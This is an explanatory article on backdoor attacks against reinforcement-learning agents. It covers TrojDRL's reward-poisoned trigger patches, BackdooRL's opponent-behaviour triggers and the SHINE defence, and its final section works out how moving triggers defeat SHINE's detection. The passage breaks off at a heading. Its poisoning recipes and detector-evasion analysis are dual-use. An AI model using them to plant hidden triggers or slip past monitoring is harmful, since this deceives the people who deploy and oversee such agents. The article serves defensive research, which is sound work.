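# Adaptive backdoor attacks on trigger detection in reinforcement learning

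## Backdoors, triggers and adaptive attackers in reinforcement learning

A backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent is behaviour that an attacker hides during training and that stays inactive until a particular signal, the trigger, appears. Until then the agent performs well, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can later present the trigger to make the agent fail. Researchers have proposed several defences that locate triggers, remove them from the agent's input or detect the behaviour they cause, and most work well against the attacks their designers tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and changes where the trigger appears, when it appears or what it looks like to evade it.

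### Learning to play Pong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, illustrates most of the idea. In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a version packaged for research, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, and each side tries to get the ball past the other. At every time step, the agent receives a picture of the game, called the state, and chooses one of six actions. Only three of these have different effects. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) points out that the other three add a press of the fire button, which makes no difference.

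The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually written π. In modern systems it is a neural network, and its output is a probability for each action. Winning a point brings a reward of +1 and losing one brings −1. A game ends when one side has 21 points; that whole game is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which in Pong therefore runs from −21 to +21, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) sets out. During training most algorithms give later rewards less weight. The return from time t onward becomes

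G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, to take an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86.

The agent's view of the game matters a good deal for backdoors. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the first networks that learned Atari games from raw pixels. They converted each 210×160 colour frame to an 84×84 grey one and gave the network the last four frames, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Later work mostly kept this arrangement. Each frame has 7,056 pixels, so the stack of four has 28,224. The literature usually calls the stack "the state", although strictly it is an observation, since the game's real state is in the emulator. An attacker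 who paints something onto the observation therefore does not change the positions of the ball and paddles in the game.

### The two aims of a backdoor

A backdoored policy has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other. It must play normally when no trigger is present, so that its clean return matches that of an honest policy, and it must misbehave reliably when the trigger appears. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, in *TrojDRL*, the study that brought backdoors to mainstream deep reinforcement learning, put this in terms of expected return. Write J(π, E) for the return that policy π can expect in the clean environment E, Ẽ for the same environment with the trigger in it, and π̃ for the backdoored policy. The attacker wants

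|J(π, E) − J(π̃, E)| < ε₁

for some small ε₁, and wants the difference J(π, Ẽ) − J(π̃, Ẽ) to be as large as possible. If an honest Pong agent wins by 20 points on average, the backdoored one should also win by about 20, and then lose heavily once the trigger shows.

Kiourti and colleagues also require |J(π, E) − J(π, Ẽ)| to be small, which means that the trigger must have little effect on an agent without a backdoor. A large black square over the middle of the screen would make any agent play Pong badly, so the drop in performance would not be evidence of a backdoor.

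The usual measure of the second aim is the attack success rate, the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, defines attack success as the probability of the target action in triggered states "irrespective of consequence". If the target action is "stay put" and the trigger appears while the ball is travelling towards the other side, the attack success rate can be perfect and the agent may lose nothing. Success rate and damage are separate quantities, so a defence can improve one without much affecting the other.

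### TrojDRL and the patch

TrojDRL began to circulate in 2019 and appeared at a conference in 2020. Its trigger is a 3×3 grey square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens. The attack is the founding example of what later authors call perturbation-based attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to what the agent observes. A short formula describes it:

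s′ = (1 − m) ⊙ s + m ⊙ Δ

Here s is the original frame, Δ holds the trigger's pixel values, and m is a mask, an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the frame. The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the frame's own pixel drops out and the trigger's pixel replaces it; where m is 0 nothing changes. Suppose the grey of the patch has a brightness of 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A black pixel under the patch becomes (1 − 1) × 0 + 1 × 128 = 128, and a pixel of brightness 200 elsewhere stays at (1 − 0) × 200 + 0 × 128 = 200. (Some authors swap the roles of m and 1 − m, among them Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, so it pays to check which convention a paper uses.)

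The patch covers 9 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, or about 0.13%. In the early version, *TrojDRL* (2019), whose six games included Pong, the patch appears only on the newest of the four stacked frames, so it covers 9 of the 28,224 input pixels, or roughly 0.03%.

How does such a speck come to control the agent? The attacker works through the rewards. The algorithm that Kiourti and colleagues attacked uses a second network to estimate V(s), the return to expect from a state if the agent behaves there as it does on average. It then makes an action more likely if the return after that action, Q(s, a), beats the average. The surplus is the action's advantage:

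A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

During training, the attacker puts the patch on a small number of observations and replaces the game's reward at those steps with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other. If a Pong agent still picks evenly among its six actions, and later rewards are ignored, its average reward in a patched state is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. The target action then has an advantage of 1.67 and each of the others has one of −0.33, so each update moves probability towards the target action. The penalty is as important as the bonus, because with only the +1s, the agent would learn to value patched states whatever action it took in them. Kiourti and colleagues tried using only +1s on Breakout, and the agent did not learn the backdoor.

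That is the targeted version. In the untargeted version, the attacker has no preferred action and rewards random ones in patched states, so the agent learns that any action is acceptable there and plays almost at random whenever the patch is visible. Kiourti and colleagues also distinguish a strong attacker, who can change the agent's actions, observations and rewards during training, from a weak one, who can change only the observations and rewards, for instance by tampering with a simulator.

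On the five games of the published version (Breakout, Qbert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber), the targeted attack needed 20,000 altered states out of 80 million, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The resulting agents chose the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. The untargeted attack needed between 80,000 and 320,000 altered states. With the trigger present, a normally trained Breakout agent lasted 822 states on average before it lost a life, and the strongly attacked one lasted 24. In Crazy Climber, the averages were 664 and 423, with spreads nearly as large as the averages, so time to failure is weak evidence of the attack's effect in that game. The difference in score is clearer, since the normal agent gained 13,870 points in that time and the backdoored agents gained none.

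The Pong calculation ignored later rewards, which a real agent takes into account. Rathbun and colleagues use two small decision problems to prove that fixed bonuses and penalties can fail for this reason. In one, once the discount factor exceeds 0.5, another action leads to future reward that outweighs the bonus, so the agent never learns the target action. In the other, the bonuses make a slow route to the goal more rewarding than the fast one, which lowers the clean return. Their own attack adjusts the altered rewards to account for the future reward the agent expects. All of these methods assume that the attacker can change rewards at will. This strong assumption motivates Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*.

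### BackdooRL and the opponent's moves

Adding pixels to an agent's input is easy in an Atari emulator but much harder on a road. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) observed in *BACKDOORL* that an attacker can drive a car past another car's camera but cannot make a landmark vanish from its view. Their attack, BackdooRL, therefore uses behaviour as the trigger. It works in two-player games, where the backdoor activates when the opponent makes certain moves. This is the first adversarial-agent attack. In Pong, the trigger could be a left paddle that freezes briefly in a way no ordinary player's would.

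Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor through imitation, whereas TrojDRL alters rewards on patched observations. They first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible. They then generated games in which the victim plays to win until the opponent gives the signal, and plays to lose from then on. Finally, they trained a single network to imitate the victim in those games. The network's memory lets it keep playing to lose after the opponent returns to normal play, but the memory fades, so it has to lose quickly.

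They tested this in four contests between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants", with standing still as the trigger. The table shows the percentage of games the victim won.

| Contest | Ordinary agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger shown | Trigger shown, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0 | 49.9 | 23.8 | 39.0 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4 | 47.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
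| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.5 | 49.9 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 35.5 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 22.5 |

The trigger lowers the victim's win rate by between 17 and 37 percentage points. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent behaves much like an ordinary agent in three of the contests, but in Sumo it wins about seven percentage points less often. The trigger can also lower the win rate by producing ties rather than losses. In Run to Goal with humanoids, 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie, and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%.

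The last column shows the results of the most obvious remedy, further training. Wang and colleagues trained the victim on 1,000 more normal episodes, hoping it would forget the backdoor. The win rate under the trigger recovered partly in three contests and dropped in the fourth, and 500 further rounds of training changed almost nothing. They conjecture that because normal play hardly ever contains the trigger, continued training strengthens the winning behaviour and leaves the losing behaviour mostly unchanged. If that is right, a defender who wants to remove a backdoor needs some idea of what the trigger is.

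### What defenders have to work with

The likely victim of both attacks is someone who downloads a policy or pays another party to train one. Such a user rarely sees the training data, and seeing it might not help much. Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones by grouping them according to the network activity they cause, but at a poisoning rate of 0.025% there were too few poisoned examples to form their own cluster.

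That leaves the defender with the finished policy, and published defences differ in what they assume the defender can do with it, more than their headline results suggest. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has the policy network, the network that estimates its future rewards, a clean environment in which the trigger never appears, and enough computing power to adjust the policy but not to train a new one. Guo and Huang also assume a clean environment, but their defender sees only the agent's observations and actions, and must judge each step as it happens. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to each action, together with statistics from earlier runs known to be clean, and assumes that the defender lacks the resources for any retraining.

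A clean environment is easy to get for Pong, since anyone can run an untouched copy of the game. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that one is often unavailable for other tasks. For a self-driving car, the defender would need a simulator of real roads and traffic, which usually takes a specialised third party to build, and once that party releases it, attackers can get it too. The defender in *SHINE* has only the operating environment, where the attacker may already be placing triggers, and recordings of the agent's episodes there. This setting is harder for the defender and probably more realistic for robots and vehicles. It also lets the attacker influence the evidence that the defender examines.

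### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. TrojDRL contains something close to an example. Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards one particular output. Kiourti and colleagues ran it on their targeted Breakout agent and recovered a pattern close to the real patch. On the untargeted agent, where the patch was just as visible, it produced four different patterns, one for each action in the game, and none of them was the trigger. The search depends on the trigger always leading to the same action, which doesn't happen in the untargeted attack.

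Every defence relies on some such assumption about what triggers look like or do, and its designers tend to base it on the attacks they know. Chen and colleagues, for example, say that their search favours small, dense patches partly because all existing perturbation-based attacks use dense patches. This is a sensible starting point, but if designers then test the defence on the same attacks, they are checking the assumption against the cases that suggested it. A good score is then little evidence that the defence would work against an attacker who had read the paper.

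It seems safer to assume that attackers know which defence they face, though some may not. The methods are public, Yu and colleagues among others have released their code, and anybody able to train a backdoored policy can run the known defences on it before handing it over. Defence papers now commonly include adaptive tests; Chen and colleagues, for instance, report two. But the designers of a defence usually choose these tests themselves, and they have little reason to look as hard for a weakness as an attacker would.

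An attacker can vary the trigger's location, timing and pattern, as well as the action it induces. Putting the patch in a different part of the screen each time weakens any defence that looks for the same pixels in every suspicious frame. Yuan and colleagues explicitly assume a trigger of fixed shape and place, whereas Chen and colleagues expected it to move and let their search return a different pattern for each state. The attacker can show the trigger at every step or once in a game, and can wait for the moment when a wrong move will do the most damage. The pattern can be a grey square, something that resembles ordinary scenery, or a sequence spread over several steps so that no single frame contains all of it. The induced action can be one fixed move, a random one, or a whole losing strategy, as in BackdooRL.

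During training, an attacker fixes the trigger's pattern, the action it induces, and whether the agent will respond to a patch that moves. The attacker can still adjust the trigger's timing after deployment, even if they learn of the defence late.

The attacker's two original aims still limit how much the trigger can vary. Wang and colleagues found that in the ants game, the victim won 40.9% of its games when its opponent stood still for only 5 steps, against 5.0% when the opponent stood still for 100, so the less conspicuous signal did much less harm. They also warn that a trigger must not too closely resemble normal opponents' behavior. Kiourti and colleagues describe an earlier backdoor, in an agent trained to navigate to a destination, that activated accidentally on clean inputs and harmed the agent's ordinary performance.

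## SHINE: locating a trigger by explaining failed episodes

SHINE looks for a trigger by explaining why the agent failed. An attacker plants a trigger to make the agent fail, so the explanation should contain it. Yuan and colleagues count an episode as failed if the agent lost the game or, in games without a winner, collected very little reward. From the failed episodes, they work out which moments were decisive and what the agent was reacting to then. They then retrain the agent to act sensibly when it sees the same thing again. The defender needs recorded episodes and access to the policy network.

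### Finding the decisive steps

SHINE searches for decisive moments with a step-level explanation, which ranks an episode's time steps by their influence on the outcome. It takes its ranking method from *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a general tool for explaining agents. EDGE needs only the recorded states, actions and final rewards. It fits a separate model that predicts how each episode ended, using a weighted sum with one term for each time step. The steps with the largest weights mattered most.

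The model has three parts. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and carries a memory forward, turns each state and action into a short list of numbers, h_t, and a small extra network turns the last of these into a summary of the whole episode, e. A Gaussian process then gives each step a single number, f_t. Gaussian processes are statistical models that give similar outputs to similar inputs, and a function called the kernel sets what counts as similar. EDGE uses a common one:

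k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

This equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart; the matrix Θ, which the model learns, sets how fast. EDGE adds together one kernel that compares steps and another that compares episodes, so the model can learn that two missed balls in different games belong together. Finally, it predicts the episode's reward y as

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

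For games that end in a win or a loss, the model converts sums of this kind into a probability for each result.

In EDGE's main version, the weights w are the same for every episode, so step 40, for example, is treated as equally important in all of them. That doesn't suit a trigger that can appear at any time. Yuan and colleagues therefore use a variant that Guo and colleagues had suggested, which computes the weights separately for each episode from h_t and e. They also require the model to behave almost linearly around each episode, because otherwise a large weight would not reliably indicate an important step.

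A plain Gaussian process would be far too slow. Fitting one requires inverting a matrix with a row for every step of every episode, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of rows. A thousand episodes of 200 steps would give 200,000 rows. EDGE replaces them with a much smaller set of representative points, which it learns along with the rest of the model.

Guo and colleagues checked EDGE's rankings by changing the agent's actions at the steps ranked as important. In one test, they took 2,000 episodes of Pong that the agent had won, found the 30 steps that EDGE most often ranked as important, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in new games. Its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when the steps were chosen by four other explanation methods.

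Another of their experiments more closely resembles a backdoor attack, although nobody had planted a backdoor in the agent. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner faced an opponent that had learned to make it stumble by falling over on purpose. In the games the runner lost, EDGE put the most weight on the steps where the opponent did this. When Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points. This suggests that a step-level explanation can identify an opponent's strange behaviour as the cause of a loss.

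SHINE needs the trigger to be visible in a good share of the steps it selects. In an ordinary lost episode of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the ball goes past the paddle. If a trigger appeared earlier and drew the paddle out of position, it may be gone before those steps begin. The selected steps are likely to show the trigger often enough when it appears at random throughout the game, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests, and less likely to when the attacker chooses the moment.

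Cheng, Yu and Xing note in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that methods like EDGE are only as faithful as the episodes they learn from, and explain little about states missing from those episodes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an alternative that learns which frames of a video it can hide while still predicting the final reward. Cheng and colleagues describe another, StateMask, which learns when an agent can act at random without changing its reward, but this requires running the agent live. Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE only with EDGE.

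### Finding the features behind the action

Once SHINE has a set of suspicious steps, it looks for the parts of the observation that drove the agent's action there. This is the feature-level explanation. Like TrojDRL's formula, it uses a mask m, with 28,224 entries for Pong, but here a 1 keeps an element of the observation and a 0 blanks it out:

s̃ = s ⊙ m

SHINE feeds the masked observation s̃ to the policy and checks whether the agent still chooses its original action. It tries to mask as much of the observation as possible without changing the actions.

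Sharing one mask across all the selected steps is important because the ball moves between frames, so no small, fixed set of pixels can show where it is. TrojDRL's patch is always in the same corner, and it is enough on its own to produce the target action. The smallest mask that preserves the agent's actions should therefore keep the patch and little else.

To learn the mask, Yuan and colleagues treat each entry m_j as a coin toss, or Bernoulli variable, that comes up 1 with probability θ_j. They then adjust the probabilities. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in a parameter changes the result, and a coin toss has no useful gradient because it jumps between 0 and 1. The concrete relaxation gets round this by replacing each toss with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with θ_j:

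m_j ≈ σ( [log(θ_j / (1 − θ_j)) + log(u_j / (1 − u_j))] / τ )

Here u_j is a random number between 0 and 1, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number into the same range, and τ is the temperature. If θ_j is 0.9, the first logarithm is 2.20. The second logarithm is 0 if u_j is 0.5, and −2.94 if u_j is 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the two mask values are 0.90 and 0.32. At a temperature of 0.1, they are almost exactly 1 and 0.0006, very close to the 1 or 0 that a real coin toss would give. The sum in the brackets is positive whenever u_j exceeds 0.1, which happens 90% of the time, matching θ_j.

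There is a second obstacle. The natural quantity to maximise is the probability of the agent's original action, averaged over all possible masks, and there are 2 to the power of 28,224 of those. The first theorem in Yuan and colleagues' paper replaces this with something easier, using Jensen's inequality:

log E_m[p(a | s, m)] ≥ E_m[log p(a | s, m)]

E_m is the average over masks. A few random masks are enough to estimate the right-hand side, and raising it raises a lower bound on the left-hand side. The right-hand side also penalises unreliable masks. For example, if half the masks give the original action a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the left-hand side is −0.69 and the right-hand side is −1.20.

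Without a penalty, this procedure would keep every pixel, since the full observation reproduces the agent's actions perfectly. The elastic-net penalty discourages this by penalizing each pixel kept. It combines the sum of the θ_j's, which pushes unimportant ones to zero, with the sum of their squares, which favours similar values for pixels that have the same effect. Suppose either of two neighbouring pixels in a patch is enough to set off the backdoor. If one is kept for certain and the other dropped, both sums equal 1. If each is kept with probability 0.5, the plain sum is still 1 but the sum of squares falls to 0.5. The penalty therefore favours recovering the whole patch over a single pixel of it.

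SHINE then averages the values of the kept pixels over the selected steps and treats the result, T, as the trigger. Selecting steps without the trigger distorts this average. For example, if a grey patch of brightness 128 appears on a black background in only 80% of the selected steps, the recovered brightness is about 102. For a trigger made of an opponent's moves, SHINE finds an unbroken run of suspicious steps in each episode and averages the runs step by step across episodes to get a short sequence of states. This works because each observation in those games is a list of measurements, some of which always describe the opponent.

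SHINE applies a last check to patches only. If the recovered trigger covers too much of the observation, SHINE discards it as a false alarm; Yuan and colleagues give 5% as an example threshold. In a single Pong frame, 5% is 353 pixels, or a square nearly 19 pixels wide, so the 3×3 patch passes easily. This check relies on the assumption that attackers want inconspicuous triggers.

### Retraining and its guarantees

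With a trigger in hand, the defender could just train the agent further in the operating environment, where the game's own rewards punish it for obeying the trigger. The trouble is that this can spoil its normal play. In the notation used for TrojDRL, with π̃ for the backdoored policy, π′ for the retrained one and Ẽ for the operating environment, Yuan and colleagues want to

maximise J(π′, Ẽ) while keeping |J(π′, E) − J(π̃, E)| ≤ ε

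The agent should collect as much as possible with the trigger around, and its clean return should stay about where it was.

Measuring J(π′, Ẽ) afresh for every candidate policy would take too many episodes, so they estimate it from episodes that the current policy has already played:

L(π′) = J(π̃, Ẽ) + Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A(s, a)

Here ρ(s) reflects how often the current policy visits state s, and A(s, a) is again the advantage. The estimate rises when π′ moves probability towards better actions, but it becomes unreliable if π′ behaves very differently from the policy that played the episodes. SHINE therefore limits the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two policies have identical action probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. One constraint limits the average divergence over all states in the operating environment, and another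 does the same for clean states alone. Yuan and colleagues set the limit at 0.01, which is tight. If an agent has two actions, lowering the probability of one from 90% to 85% gives a divergence of 0.011.

This limit would be too tight as a cap on the agent's total change in the operating environment, because an agent has to change much more than that to stop responding to a trigger. In that environment, the limit makes sense only if it applies to each round of retraining separately. On clean states, SHINE compares the agent with the original policy throughout.

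The guarantee for the operating environment rests on an established result about policy updates:

J(π′, Ẽ) ≥ L(π′) − C · max_s KL(π̃(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s))

where C is a constant. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return, so any update that raises the right-hand side cannot make the agent worse. The guarantee is that the agent won't do worse with the trigger around. It does not say that the agent will recover fully, or that the backdoor will be gone.

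For clean play, the paper's second theorem states that

|J(π̃, E) − J(π′, E)| ≤ C · max_s KL(π̃(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s))

with the maximum taken over clean states. As printed, this is too strong. Consider a one-step game where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and a policy that picks each half of the time. Raising the probability of the better action to 0.51 changes the return by 0.01 and gives a divergence of about 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. Raising it only to 0.501 changes the return by 0.001 and gives a divergence of about 0.000002, so C must be at least 500. Smaller changes need still larger constants, and no fixed C covers them all. A similar bound with the square root of the divergence does hold. It supports the same general conclusion, that an agent whose clean behaviour barely changes will have nearly the same clean return, but it is much looser for small changes. SHINE also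 limits the average divergence, whereas both bounds concern the maximum.

A more practical weakness is that the defender has to know which states are clean. SHINE applies the mask to each new state and compares what is left with T, treating the state as triggered if the two are close and as clean otherwise. If T is wrong, some triggered states will be treated as clean, and the constraint meant to preserve normal play will also preserve the backdoor behavior in those states.

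### The tests and the older defences

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE against TrojDRL's targeted attack in three Atari games, BackdooRL in three two-player contests, and an attack on teams of cooperating agents in StarCraft battles. They trained the teams with two algorithms, QMIX and COMA. They simulated the operating environment by showing the trigger with a fixed probability at each step.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues adapted three defences from image classification to agents by treating each action as a label. Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), searches for a small pattern that produces each label the classifier can output. If the network has a backdoor, the target label should need a much smaller pattern than the rest, because the trigger works as a shortcut. FeatureRE, from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), also looks for a mask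 and a pattern, but mainly among the network's internal features instead of its input pixels. *STRIP*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), tests single inputs by blending a suspicious image with various others and checking whether the prediction changes. The prediction should vary with the blend if the image is normal, but tends to stay the same if it contains a trigger.

They measured restoration fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the recovered trigger is real) with recall (how much of the real trigger the method recovered). A method that found all 9 pixels of a patch plus 3 wrong ones would have precision 0.75, recall 1 and F1 score 0.86. In Pong, SHINE scored 0.998, FeatureRE 0.936, STRIP 0.853 and Neural Cleanse 0.268. On the StarCraft attack, SHINE scored 0.936 and Neural Cleanse 0.045. Against BackdooRL, where the older defences don't apply, SHINE scored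 between 0.930 and 0.981.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the older defences' results to their neglect of sequential decisions. Neural Cleanse's results may also have a simpler explanation. An agent often rates two actions almost equally, particularly in Pong, where several of the six actions do the same thing. A tiny, meaningless pattern can then change which action it chooses, so the smallest pattern that does this need not be the trigger.

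The next table shows how the agents performed before and after retraining. The figures for the Atari games are average scores and the rest are percentages of games won. "Further training" means ordinary training in the operating environment without SHINE.

| Task | Trigger present: before | Further training | SHINE | No trigger: before | Further training | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 0.680 | 0.286 | 0.734 |
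| Breakout | 16.40 | 20.37 | 28.63 | 22.33 | 21.82 | 25.35 |
| Space Invaders | 108.3 | 639.0 | 832.9 | 685.3 | 723.2 | 835.1 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6 | 82.6 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 38.4 | 49.5 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 16.2 | 37.6 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 |

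The Pong scores appear to come from episodes that last a single point, worth +1 or −1, which is how Guo and colleagues treated the game. If so, the backdoored agent won about half of its points when the trigger was present, and the retrained agent won about 86%. In every task, SHINE had the best result with the trigger present. It also preserved or improved clean performance in nearly every task, whereas further training alone cut the clean Pong score by more than half.

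The Breakout result is weak evidence that SHINE removes backdoors. Yuan and colleagues also ran agents without a backdoor in both environments, to check that SHINE does not harm them. It had very little effect, with the Pong agent's clean score going from 0.778 to 0.769. But before any retraining, the Breakout agent without a backdoor scored 27.50 without the trigger and 19.50 with it, a fall of 29%. The backdoored agent's score fell by 27%. The trigger patch evidently makes Breakout harder for any agent, so these averages provide no evidence that the backdoor did additional damage, or that SHINE's gain came from removing it. The evidence is much better in Pong and Space Invaders, where the patch did not appreciably lower the scores of agents without a backdoor.

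The ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time, supports the two-stage design. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the step-level explanation and fitted the mask to every recorded state in Pong, the retrained agent scored only 0.109 with the trigger present, and its clean score fell from 0.680 to −0.023. This would be expected if most of the recorded states were clean, because the mask would then pick up the features that normally guide play, and SHINE would protect the wrong states.

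However, a high-fidelity trigger doesn't guarantee that retraining will work well. The Pong agent scored 0.124 after retraining with FeatureRE's trigger (fidelity 0.936), but 0.698 with a SHINE trigger (fidelity 0.978) that Yuan and colleagues recovered from a smaller set of recordings. Either small errors in the trigger greatly reduce the retrained agent's score, or the F1 score doesn't measure something that matters for retraining. The score after retraining is therefore a better measure of the defence than fidelity.

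That smaller set contained 20 failed episodes and 180 successful ones, compared with 100 and 900 in the full set. SHINE performed almost as well with a fifth of the data, which is useful because every recorded failure has already done damage. SHINE needs a moderate amount of computing. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one professional graphics card and retraining took 5, for a total of 17 GPU-hours. Neural Cleanse also needed 12 hours for its search, and FeatureRE needed 15.

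SHINE did less well against TrojDRL's untargeted attack in Pong, where the trigger leads to random actions. It scored 0.530 with the trigger present, compared with 0.412 for further training alone. The mask works by preserving the agent's actions, and there is little to preserve when those actions are random. SHINE's clean score in Pong also depends on its settings, although Yuan and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to them. Tripling the weight of the elastic-net penalty lowered the score from 0.734 to 0.522, and raising the KL limit from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered it to 0.333. A defender without a clean environment can't measure this score, and so may not notice that the settings are bad.

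### What an attacker could target

SHINE depends on the trigger causing a visible loss of reward. Yu and colleagues object that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, so a defence that starts from failures would miss it. They cite *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, but that paper supports the objection less than it seems to. Its attack, Q-Incept, keeps altered rewards within the game's natural range during training, so a victim who inspects or clips the training rewards sees nothing odd. SHINE uses the rewards that the agent collects after deployment, and Q-Incept does nothing to keep those normal. In the paper's own example, a car drives off the road. When Yu and colleagues later re-tested SHINE against a reward-constrained attack, they measured how much of the lost performance it recovered, so the attack must have caused a loss.

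The objection holds even without that citation, because an agent can take the target action without losing any reward. For example, a delivery robot might be rewarded for arriving on time. An attacker could make it pause beside a particular door for a few seconds, long enough for its camera to record what is inside, and its reward would hardly change.

Yuan and colleagues anticipated this point in an appendix, where they write that an attack which doesn't significantly reduce the agent's total reward is "considered unsuccessful and not that valuable for defending". This follows from the definition of a backdoor attack that they took from TrojDRL and BackdooRL. It is reasonable for Pong, where the agent can lose only points, but much less convincing for robots and cars, whose reward functions cover only the harms their designers thought of. For those systems, Yuan and colleagues are in effect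 conceding that SHINE leaves out some attacks.

SHINE also begins only after the backdoor has worked at least once. Yuan and colleagues call it a postmortem defence and accept that a single activation may be too harmful in extremely critical applications. Their smallest test used 20 failures, so in practice one activation may not be enough to locate the trigger. Guo and Huang point out that SHINE also has to wait for an episode to finish before it can identify the triggered steps. It therefore offers little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and an attacker who rarely activates the backdoor can delay the collection of evidence.

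The recordings may also contain failures unrelated to the trigger. Yuan and colleagues reply that the operating environment will contain triggered failures too, and that the elastic-net penalty will leave only the trigger in the mask. That is plausible when triggered failures are common, but in the ablation the mask does badly when too many of its states are clean.

Finally, SHINE assumes that the attacker has planted one backdoor and that a patch keeps the same shape and position. The shared mask isolates the patch because the patch stays still while the ball moves. If the patch also moves, the mask has to include every place where it has appeared, which increases the elastic-net penalty, and averaging makes the patch fainter. For example, a patch of brightness 128 that appears equally often in ten separate places on a black background would average about 13 in each, too faint to match the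 real trigger when SHINE separates clean states from triggered ones.

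## Moving and disguised triggers against SHINE

SHINE searches for one small set of pixels that explains all the suspicious actions together, so an attacker can make the trigger much harder to find by moving the patch around. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of adaptive attacks, where they also consider triggers whose pixel values make them hard to mask out and attacks on the explanation method. They ran experiments on only the moving and hard-to-mask triggers, and only in Pong.

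### What movement does to a shared mask

Suppose a 3×3 patch of brightness 128 appears on a black background, equally often in each of the four corners. A mask that keeps only the top left corner preserves the patch in the policy's input for a quarter of the triggered steps, so it explains a quarter of the triggered actions. To explain them all, the mask must keep 36 pixels instead of 9.

The elastic-net penalty discourages a mask that keeps all four corners, but it is probably too weak to prevent one. Suppose the agent picks evenly among its six actions when the whole observation is blank, and almost always takes the target action when it sees the patch. The patch then raises the log-probability of that action from −1.79 to about 0. If the patch stays in one place, each of its 9 pixels contributes about 0.20 to the average gain over all triggered steps. If it moves evenly among four corners,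 each pixel contributes about 0.05. Yuan and colleagues set the weight of the penalty at 0.0001, so the penalty for keeping a pixel is still far smaller than the gain.

The averaging step does more harm. Each corner is grey in a quarter of the steps and black in the rest, so the recovered trigger T has a brightness of 32 in all 36 pixels. SHINE then compares each new state with T. A state with the patch in one corner differs from T by 96 in 9 pixels and by 32 in the other 27, so its straight-line distance from T is √(9 × 96² + 27 × 32²), or about 333. A clean state differs from T by 32 in all 36 pixels, so its distance is 192, which makes it closer to T than the triggered state is.

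No threshold fixes this. With a threshold between 192 and 333, SHINE mistakes triggered states for clean ones and clean states for triggered ones, so it protects the backdoor instead of normal play. A lower threshold makes every state count as clean, which also protects the backdoor, and a higher one leaves normal play unprotected. On a black background, the reversal of clean and triggered states begins once the patch has more than two equally likely positions.

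With 40 separate positions, the mask must cover 360 pixels, more than the example limit of 5% of a frame (about 353 pixels). SHINE would then discard the trigger as a false alarm, and the defender might conclude that the agent has no backdoor. An 84×84 frame has room for 784 such patches without overlap, so an attacker has plenty of positions to choose from.

### The attempt to plant a moving trigger

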